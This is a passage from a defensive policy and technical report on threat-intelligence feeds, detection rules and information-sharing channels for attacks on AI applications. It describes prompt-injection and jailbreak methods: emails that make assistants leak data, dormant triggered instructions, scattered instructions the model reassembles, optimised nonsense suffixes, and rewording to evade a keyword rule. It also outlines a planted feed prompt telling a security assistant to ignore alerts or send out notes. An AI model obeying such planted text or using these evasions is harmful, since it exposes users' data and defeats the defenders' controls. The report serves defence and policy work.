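0DIN itself says that the reports are verified and that the feed contains "the exact tactics being used against deployed models". Submissions come from people 0DIN pays to attack real models. A verified submission is therefore good evidence that an attack works, but it does not show that a criminal has used it.

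The number of entries is also hard to interpret. 0DIN's product page *SusFactor* reports 874 verified submissions, while a paper by 0DIN's staff describes a snapshot of the feed with about 4,000 attacks. One submission may contain several attack prompts, which could account for the difference.

Most of the published findings are about jailbreaks. Of 31 disclosures in 0DIN's public index, 29 have "guardrail jailbreak" in the title. Only one title describes an indirect injection, an email that made Mistral's Le Chat leak data. The paid feed may have a different mix, but 0DIN sold it under the name *Jailbreak Feed* as recently as May 2026. Before subscribing, a company worried about an email assistant should ask how many entries involve outside content.

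### PromptIntel and the NOVA rules

0DIN reserves its signatures for paying customers, but the rules of NOVA, an open-source detection tool, are public. NOVA's creator, the security researcher Thomas Roccia, also built PromptIntel, a shared collection of hostile prompts. He calls the signs of an attack in a prompt "indicators of prompt compromise". His categories cover manipulation of the model, abuse of its normal functions, suspicious patterns in prompts and abnormal outputs.

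One PromptIntel record that dogesec reproduces is for a prompt asking a model to write a program that receives commands over a network and runs them. The record contains the full prompt, a severity, the type of threat, six hashes of related malware and a NOVA rule. The rule has three kinds of test:

- Keyword tests look for particular words, including "socket", a programming term for a network connection.
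- Semantic tests measure how close the prompt's meaning is to a description of the attack.
- A model test asks a language model whether the prompt requests such a program.

The rule's final condition combines these tests by requiring "socket" and certain other keywords, plus either a semantic match or a positive answer from the model. According to dogesec, NOVA rules still work when an attacker rewords the prompt, but this rule does so only if the new wording keeps the required keywords. An attacker who describes the connection without the word "socket" avoids detection. Removing the keyword requirement would catch more versions, but would probably also flag more harmless programming questions.

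The record also concerns an attack that used AI, rather than one on an AI application. Such a rule could help a model's provider find abusive customers but would do little to protect a mailbox.

Converting these records to STIX can lose important information. In dogesec's design, the confidence field comes from users' average rating. Nobody had rated this record, so it scored zero, and a subscriber's software could not distinguish it from a record that everyone considered worthless. The design also sets a start date but no expiry date, so the rule would stay active indefinitely.

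Some rules are based on guesses about the original attack. In an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the writer explains that a report from Anthropic described how attackers used its model but left out the exact prompts. The writer therefore inferred what the prompts might have been and based NOVA rules on them. Without the original prompts, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the rules would have caught them.

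### Catalogues of methods

A catalogue of methods avoids the problem of endless rewording, because each entry describes how an attack works. The best established for AI is MITRE ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK. It groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and adds countermeasures and case studies. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). It has grown quickly since, and MITRE now updates it monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

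ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in an incident. Companies can use these grades to separate proven threats from theoretical ones, which they cannot do with a severity score alone.

The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) classifies injections in more detail. In July 2026 it announced 18 additions that brought its taxonomy to over 200 techniques. One is an instruction that does nothing until a chosen word or event triggers it. Another scatters the parts of an instruction through a harmless-looking list and has the model reassemble them. Each technique has an identifier, and CrowdStrike advises teams to record all the techniques in an attack, because the label "prompt injection" alone doesn't show which control failed.

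The size of such a taxonomy is a poor measure of its coverage, because its makers can raise the total by dividing the same attacks more finely. The claim that CrowdStrike's taxonomy is the largest in the industry comes from CrowdStrike itself, which also sells a product that detects these attacks.

Information can become less accurate as it passes from one catalogue to another. CrowdStrike's announcement illustrates the techniques with made-up examples and reports no specific victim. CraftedSignal produced an entry from the announcement the same day. One field in the entry marks the techniques as not exploited, but its text says adversaries are exploiting them. The entry had 38 indicators by the end of July, according to CraftedSignal's *CrowdStrike Uncovers New Prompt Injection Techniques* (2026), although the announcement contains no file hashes or server addresses from a real attack.

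Oligo estimated that the machines possibly compromised in ShadowRay were worth almost $1 billion, but *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) presents nearly the same sum as the cost to users of the hijacked machines and computing time. A subscriber should trace an important claim to its first source before acting on it.

### What a fuller feed would hold

Krawczyk and colleagues argue that a feed for AI should cover the whole life of a system. It would record hashes and addresses, as well as suspicious changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), odd patterns in training data and altered training scripts. Subscribers could search for both exact matches and similar items.

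The existing sources do not yet support this. Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature. The database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but many are accidents or misuse with no attack on an AI system. The AI Vulnerability Database showed only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. The researchers also used a review by the security firm HiddenLayer to sort 11 sets of injection prompts by quality, and recommended only four. One rejected set has 602,000 prompts but no labels to separate successful attacks from harmless text.

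Their proposal is strongest for model files, which a company can hash and compare. For planted text, they don't show that any indicator would work reliably. They also say little about agents' behaviour. A useful entry for the email assistant would describe the steps from the outside text to the harmful tool call, which may stay the same when the wording changes.

### Ten injections in a million documents

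Rare attacks cause the same trouble for a detector as rare successes do for a scanner's automatic judge, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a company has a million emails and files, ten of which contain injections. Its detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will produce

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 comes from a real injection. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding the nine or ten real injections takes more than 330 hours.

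In general, let *p* be the share of documents that contain an attack, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half of this company's alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about one false alarm per 105,000 harmless documents. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would need to run about 315,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

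0DIN gives its customers a similar warning about SusFactor, a classifier it trained partly on its feed. At the default settings, SusFactor catches 88% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of harmless prompts. *Calibrating 0DIN SusFactor for Your Traffic* calculates that if 1% of prompts are attacks, only about one in 11 flagged prompts is an attack. 0DIN therefore advises against automatic blocking at those settings unless the customer has allowed for these false alarms. If ten prompts in a million were attacks, the same rates would produce about 90,000 false alarms.

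The 9% may overstate false alarms in everyday use, because it comes from only 100 harmless prompts in one benchmark. On another benchmark, SusFactor wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, but about 24% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks. A company's false-alarm rate will depend on how often its staff write prompts that resemble attacks. 0DIN recommends measuring it on at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from the customer's own traffic, and preferably 1,000 of each.

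The company can reduce false alarms by requiring a second sign of attack. It might investigate a flagged document only if the assistant then tried to send data to an unfamiliar address. If that happened after one in 1,000 of the wrongly flagged documents, about ten false alarms would remain. The company would miss thefts that use a familiar service, as EchoLeak did, but it could investigate the remaining alarms properly.

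### Attacks that are newer than the detector

A feed is worth paying for if it helps detect attacks that aren't already in it. The most direct evidence comes from *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, who all work for 0DIN. They trained one version of their classifier with 3,426 attacks from the feed and another without them, then tested both on 338 jailbreaks from a public benchmark. The version trained with the feed missed 12.1% of the jailbreaks, and the other missed 77.5%.

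This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the version without the feed was much less likely to flag any prompt. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for the version with the feed. A fairer measure is how often a detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. This happened 95% of the time with the feed and 73% without it, so the feed still helped considerably.

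Most of the improvement was on attacks that end in a seemingly nonsensical string, which a program has optimised to make the model comply. Without the feed, the classifier missed 85% to 96% of these, depending on the type. On fluent attacks written by PAIR, removing the feed raised the miss rate only from 11.6% to 31.9%. Silverstein and colleagues credit the skill of human researchers, but anyone with an open model can generate the nonsense strings automatically. A developer might get much of the same benefit by adding such strings to public training data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

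The result comes from one training run for each version, on English prompts only. It also doesn't apply to the email assistant, because 0DIN did not design SusFactor to find instructions inside retrieved documents. Nobody outside the company can repeat the training without access to the feed.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), an independent academic study, used ten months of dated conversations to test how well detectors work as attacks change. A detector trained at one point became less effective against later jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own labels cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations. This supports regular updates, but not necessarily a commercial feed, since the detector improved without new labels from people. A 0.1% error rate would still produce about 1,000 false alarms in the company's million documents.

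These were jailbreaks that users happened to try, not attacks written to defeat the detector. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to a defense do much better. No one appears to have published an independent test of 0DIN's signatures or NOVA's rules on indirect injections newer than those signatures or rules.

### Four uses for one feed

Blocking is the most demanding use, because the software has to decide at once and a mistake stops someone's work. Exact matches suit blocking because they rarely flag harmless text, and they catch people who copy a published payload, as some site owners in the web surveys seem to have done. When a broader signature matches, restricting the assistant's tools for that session is safer than deleting an email.

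Retesting avoids the base-rate problem because the tester knows that every prompt is an attack. 0DIN supplies probes that work with garak, and Cunningham and Dotter describe planned software for rehearsing injections against company chatbots. The tester still has to deliver the attacks by the route an outsider would use.

After learning of a new attack method, analysts can search a company's logs for past attacks that used it. They can tolerate more false alarms here than in an automatic filter, especially if they limit the search to the weeks before a fix. The search only works if the logs include the retrieved text and the tool calls.

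A feed can also help a company decide what to fix first, even if it detects no attacks. The Le Chat entry in 0DIN's index shows that an email can make an assistant leak data, so the company could check whether its own assistant has the same weakness and fix it. That fix would protect against versions of the email that nobody has written yet. 0DIN seems to recognise that a list has limits on its own. When it announced SusFactor, it wrote that its customers "do not want a list of ways their model can be broken".

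### Attack text in the wrong hands, or the wrong model

A feed with working prompts is also useful to attackers. 0DIN limits this by charging for its sample prompts, but its free plan includes packs of scanner probes, which must contain attack text or a way to generate it. PromptIntel shares full prompts with anyone who has an access key. Attackers may already know many of these prompts, and defenders need realistic examples for testing. The case for restricting access is strongest when an attack is new and still works on a product in use. As with an advisory, the feed could describe the mechanism to everyone and give the payload only to vetted testers.

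The prompts in a feed can also do harm without a human attacker reading them. Filigran, which makes the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI, offers a connector that imports the full text of each PromptIntel prompt. If a security team asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's entries, the assistant reads injections that could affect it. An attacker could write a prompt that tells the assistant to ignore an alert or send out the team's notes, and submit it to an open collection.

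No public report of such an attack seems to exist, but the conditions for one are common. Security assistants often have access to sensitive logs, and some can block addresses or close alerts. Feed operators use AI too. CraftedSignal, for example, has a model match attackers' names in new entries to its catalogue.

It is safest to keep the attack text in a field that the assistant can't read, and to give the assistant only the description and identifiers. Encoding the text is weaker protection, because an agent may decode it, as Manus did with the email from Salt Labs. An assistant that has to read the attack text should have no access to private data and no tools that can change anything.

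## Who shares information about attacks on AI, and what holds sharing back?

A feed can include an attack only after somebody has reported it. Suppose the company finds in its logs that a planted email made its assistant forward an employee's files to a stranger. It can tell the assistant's vendor, but other companies with similar assistants won't learn of the attack unless the vendor publishes an advisory. None of the three vendors in Guan's case published one. The company could instead report the attack to an organization that passes warnings on to others.

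### Where a report goes

| Channel | Who submits | Who sees the report | What the operator or sender removes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation | MITRE, then contributors it has accepted | Details that identify the victim | Anonymised reports, for accepted contributors |
| CISA's playbook | AI providers, developers and users | CISA, then whoever the sender's marking allows | Unrelated personal data | Warnings and advice |
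| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Other members | Not public | Other members' findings |
| Gold Eagle | Finders of software flaws, especially those found with AI | US agencies, then the software's maker | Duplicates and reports that fail validation | A coordinated repair |

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, opened its scheme in October 2024 with more than 15 partner companies. Anyone can send a report through a public website, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with a group of trusted contributors. It considers submitters for membership of that group, so a company that sends in a report may receive nothing until MITRE admits it as a member.

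The details that make a report useful can also identify the victim, even with the name removed. The planted email may mention a real project, and the documents that the assistant retrieved alongside it are even more revealing. But if the report includes only the fact that an email made an assistant leak files, it adds little to what other companies already know from EchoLeak. They need to know what kind of content contained the injected instructions, which tool call sent the data out and which safeguard failed to stop the attack. A company can usually describe all of this without quoting the email.

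In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which sets out voluntary processes for sharing information (CISA, 2025). According to CISA's press release, the playbook is for companies that adopt AI as well as those that develop it, so the company with the email assistant could use it too. The sender of a report labels it using the Traffic Light Protocol, whose four colour codes set how widely recipients may share it. CISA can then compare the report with others and warn its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which include companies and foreign agencies.

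This depends on CISA having the staff and standing to do the work, and both are in doubt. In February 2026 the agency was trying to replace staff it had lost, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The White House later set up an AI task force and left CISA out of the public discussion of it. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure as a result.

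The largest developers have their own exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. The Forum concentrates on dangers to public safety and national security, so its scope clearly covers a universal jailbreak but may not cover a prompt injection that empties one mailbox. A company that only uses a model can't submit anything, so it has to report an attack to the developer and hope the developer passes it on. Members share in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they share.

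Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than reports of attacks on AI. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said the aim was to stop organisations wasting effort on the same vulnerabilities. Each report is first validated and checked for duplicates. If it meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to deal with vendors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Because Gold Eagle's purpose is to get validated flaws patched, it would suit the code-execution flaw in Flowise's connector settings but would be a poor fit for a planted email that works on one attempt in 20.

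In August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations in an NVIDIA-led alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a channel for the incidents that Gold Eagle doesn't cover. Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organisations would hear about them promptly. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the tools, monitoring and people involved, and could publish tests and detection rules for others to reuse. No single vendor would control the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails.

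Krell also argues that an agent's failure leaves no patch to issue, which is only partly right because a vendor can often remove a permission the agent did not need. His point about near misses is stronger, though companies can report only the ones they notice. SAFE was still a draft open to comment when its backers announced it, so it has no record to judge.

### Tiered sharing in the Gray Swan competition

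The competition on indirect prompt injection shows, on a small scale, how to share attack text without giving it all to everyone. Each participating developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open models. A British and an American government institute get all the attacks, and the public gets a small subset.

These terms avoid several difficulties of sharing real incidents. The users in the scenarios were invented, so nobody has to remove personal data. The organisers had already measured which attacks worked. The parties could also settle the terms in advance, whereas a company that has just lost files has to negotiate with its lawyers while the attacker may still be active.

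But the terms keep some of the most useful attacks from the developers who need them. The few attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked well on the other models, but Google would not receive them because they target a rival's closed model. Anthropic would receive the attacks on Alibaba's open Qwen3 VL, which were useless against Opus 4.5. Developers can also attack open models without anyone's help, so shared attacks on those models are least useful to the companies with the most robust models.

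The restriction is reasonable because a developer may be unwilling to enter a competition if its rivals receive working attacks on its product. The two institutes could avoid this problem by running each attack on every model and privately warning any developer whose model fails. They could also release attacks to all the developers after a fixed delay, as in coordinated disclosure, once the model's owner has had time to train against them.

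Later rounds may already be more open. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with attacks that people had written against other models, including at least one of Google's, so either Anthropic received the attacks or somebody ran them for it.

### The AI-ISAC that remains a plan

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, collects threat reports from organisations in one field, such as banking or water supply, and sends warnings back to them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

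On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan for the government's AI information-sharing centre "a pre-decisional memo" with several options still open. He knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government seems not to have announced an opening since, so the centre is best regarded as a proposal that can't yet take reports.

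The name AI-ISAC causes confusion because a private body launched under it in October 2025. That body is separate from the centre in the Action Plan, and companies that join it are not joining a government scheme.

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, argues that a new centre for AI threats is unnecessary. It says that the government can already send intelligence on these threats to existing centres through trusted procedures, and that those centres know how a threat affects their own members and exchange warnings through a national council. It also argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that there is no more reason to set up an ISAC for AI than for phishing, which has none.

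The government argues that AI security affects every sector. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC dedicated to a technology rather than an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen also said that the government wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group".

The phishing comparison works for criminals who use AI, but not for attacks on AI applications. A hospital, a bank and a water company may all use the same email assistant, and a planted email that works against it at the bank could also work at the hospital. The assistant's developer is best placed to spot the pattern, but it belongs to none of those sectors. The IT-ISAC already covers technology companies and says it has dedicated forums for AI threats, so this doesn't prove that a new body is needed.

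A new centre would be worthwhile if model developers and the makers of connectors would share information there that they won't share elsewhere. The government has not shown that they would. It also hasn't made clear what the centre would cover. Cybersecurity Dive expects warnings about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models, but only the last is about attacks on AI. Until the government decides, it could ask an existing ISAC to run a cross-sector group for AI applications, and move the group later if it became too large for that ISAC.

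### A law that keeps expiring

Companies hesitate to share partly because a report can be used against them. A customer whose files were stolen might use it in a lawsuit, or a journalist might obtain it from the government through a freedom-of-information request. Competitors that exchange information also risk violating antitrust law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks but does not require companies to share. (It has the same initials as the agency but is separate from it.) Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protection from antitrust claims and from liability for monitoring one's own systems, and an exemption for shared information from freedom-of-information laws. A company that shares also keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privilege.

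Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it three times, each time for less than a year.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a stopgap funding law |

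The February renewal also covered the gaps retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that shared information during the gaps was therefore protected, but it could not have known that when it decided to share.

In early November 2026, Congress had still not decided what would happen to the Act after 11 December. Thirty-five business associations wanted it to keep section 1706 of the House's defence bill, which would extend the Act to 2035. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. A vote to start debate failed by 50 to 46 in July because of disputes over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a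 long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

It is unclear how much harm the lapses do. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the administration's approach to AI security depends heavily on it. But the first lapse lasted six weeks and seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to backdate the protection, or relied on contracts they already had. Uncertainty about renewal probably matters more to a company that has never shared anything, because its lawyers have to approve a new process under a law that may expire within weeks.

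### Does a prompt count as a "cyber threat indicator"?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Congress wrote the definitions of both nearly seven years before the term "prompt injection" existed, and the February 2026 extension left them unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. Whether the definitions cover a malicious prompt depends on what the prompt does.

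An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of several things, including a security vulnerability, "a method of defeating a security control", and a way of getting a legitimate user to enable an attack unwittingly. The EchoLeak email clearly fits, because it got past Microsoft's classifier and two other protections and relied on an employee asking an innocent question. A forged record like those Choi and colleagues describe should also count, because it exploits a vulnerability even though it contains no instruction.

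Jailbreaks are harder to fit under the Act's antitrust exemption. The shared information must describe something related to a "cybersecurity threat", which the Act defines as an action that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition excludes an action that only breaks consumer terms of service. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has taken no data and damaged no system, and may have broken only those terms. A developer that shares the prompt with a rival therefore can't be confident that the exemption applies. The developer has a much stronger case if the jailbreak was one step in a data theft.

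This is a serious gap for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are competitors and whose agreement covers jailbreaks. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI to the Act, which would be useful but would not by itself make a breach of terms of service a cybersecurity threat. No court seems to have ruled on the question, but Congress could settle it by adding a sentence on inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

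The Act also requires a company to check an indicator before sharing it and remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. A file hash contains nothing to remove, but the record of an attack on an email assistant may include the employee's question, a colleague's address and pages of retrieved mail. The company can replace each name with a label such as "employee 1", which keeps the structure of the attack, but somebody has to read the whole record to do it.

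### What ANCHOR-CI doesn't protect

Companies also share information with the government in meetings. From 2006 they did so under a framework called CIPAC, which the Trump administration abolished in 2025. The decision drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CIPAC's successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), has four types of council and an initial term of two years. Andersen told reporters in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators who had no clear place in CIPAC.

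A council could be a good place for a bank and a hospital to compare attacks on their AI assistants. The department set up ANCHOR-CI under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets it exempt advisory committees from open-meeting rules. The exemption keeps discussions private, but it does not give a member immunity if a customer later sues over what the company disclosed. For that protection, the company has to rely on the 2015 Act.

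If the Act lapsed, the council could still meet, but a careful lawyer would tell the company to speak only in general terms. Even with the Act in force, it protects only indicators and defensive measures, not everything said in a meeting. A company's description of a flawed approval process or an employee's mistake may not be covered by either law.

### Duties to report in Europe

The EU relies more on compulsory reporting. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw in its product must notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The response team passes the notice to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, and the manufacturer must tell affected users. This is a better way to inform customers than any of the voluntary American schemes offers. But services that people use only through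 a website mostly fall outside the Act, and so would many AI assistants.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident centres on outcomes such as deaths, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a stolen sales forecast would not normally qualify. The reporting duty also doesn't oblige the AI Office to warn other developers.

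In Britain, a company can report any cyber incident to the National Cyber Security Centre. The clearest arrangement for sharing attacks on AI specifically is with Gray Swan, under which the UK AI Security Institute receives all the attacks from the competition.

### Has sharing stopped an attack?

To show that a channel prevented an attack, its operator would need evidence of a dated warning, a recipient who changed something because of it, and a later attempt that failed but would have succeeded before the change. No public record seems to document all three for any of these channels when the target was an AI application.

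Supporters of the 2015 Act cite other kinds of attack as evidence of its value. Wiley Rein, a law firm that favours renewing the Act, credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders in the United States, and shared information with 80 other countries. This is reasonable evidence that sharing can limit an intrusion, though the source supports renewal and the attack did not target an AI application. CNAS gives the example of an attack carried out largely by an AI system, but Anthropic detected it through its own monitoring before there was any information to share.

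The closest evidence for AI comes from the competition, which gave participating developers attacks on their models. Kurakin and colleagues found that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now resist nearly all of these attacks. Training on the shared attacks may have helped, but the developers also train on attacks they generate themselves, and nobody has separated the two effects. New attacks written for the same models still worked.

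The attacks on Ray and Flowise servers suggest that a warning is often not enough. Oligo found a second campaign against open Ray servers 20 months after it had publicly described the first, and some Flowise operators had probably still not installed the fix six months after its release. The information was freely available in both cases. A sharing body could do more good by finding and contacting the owners of exposed servers, and could measure its success by counting how many of those servers were still exposed a month later.
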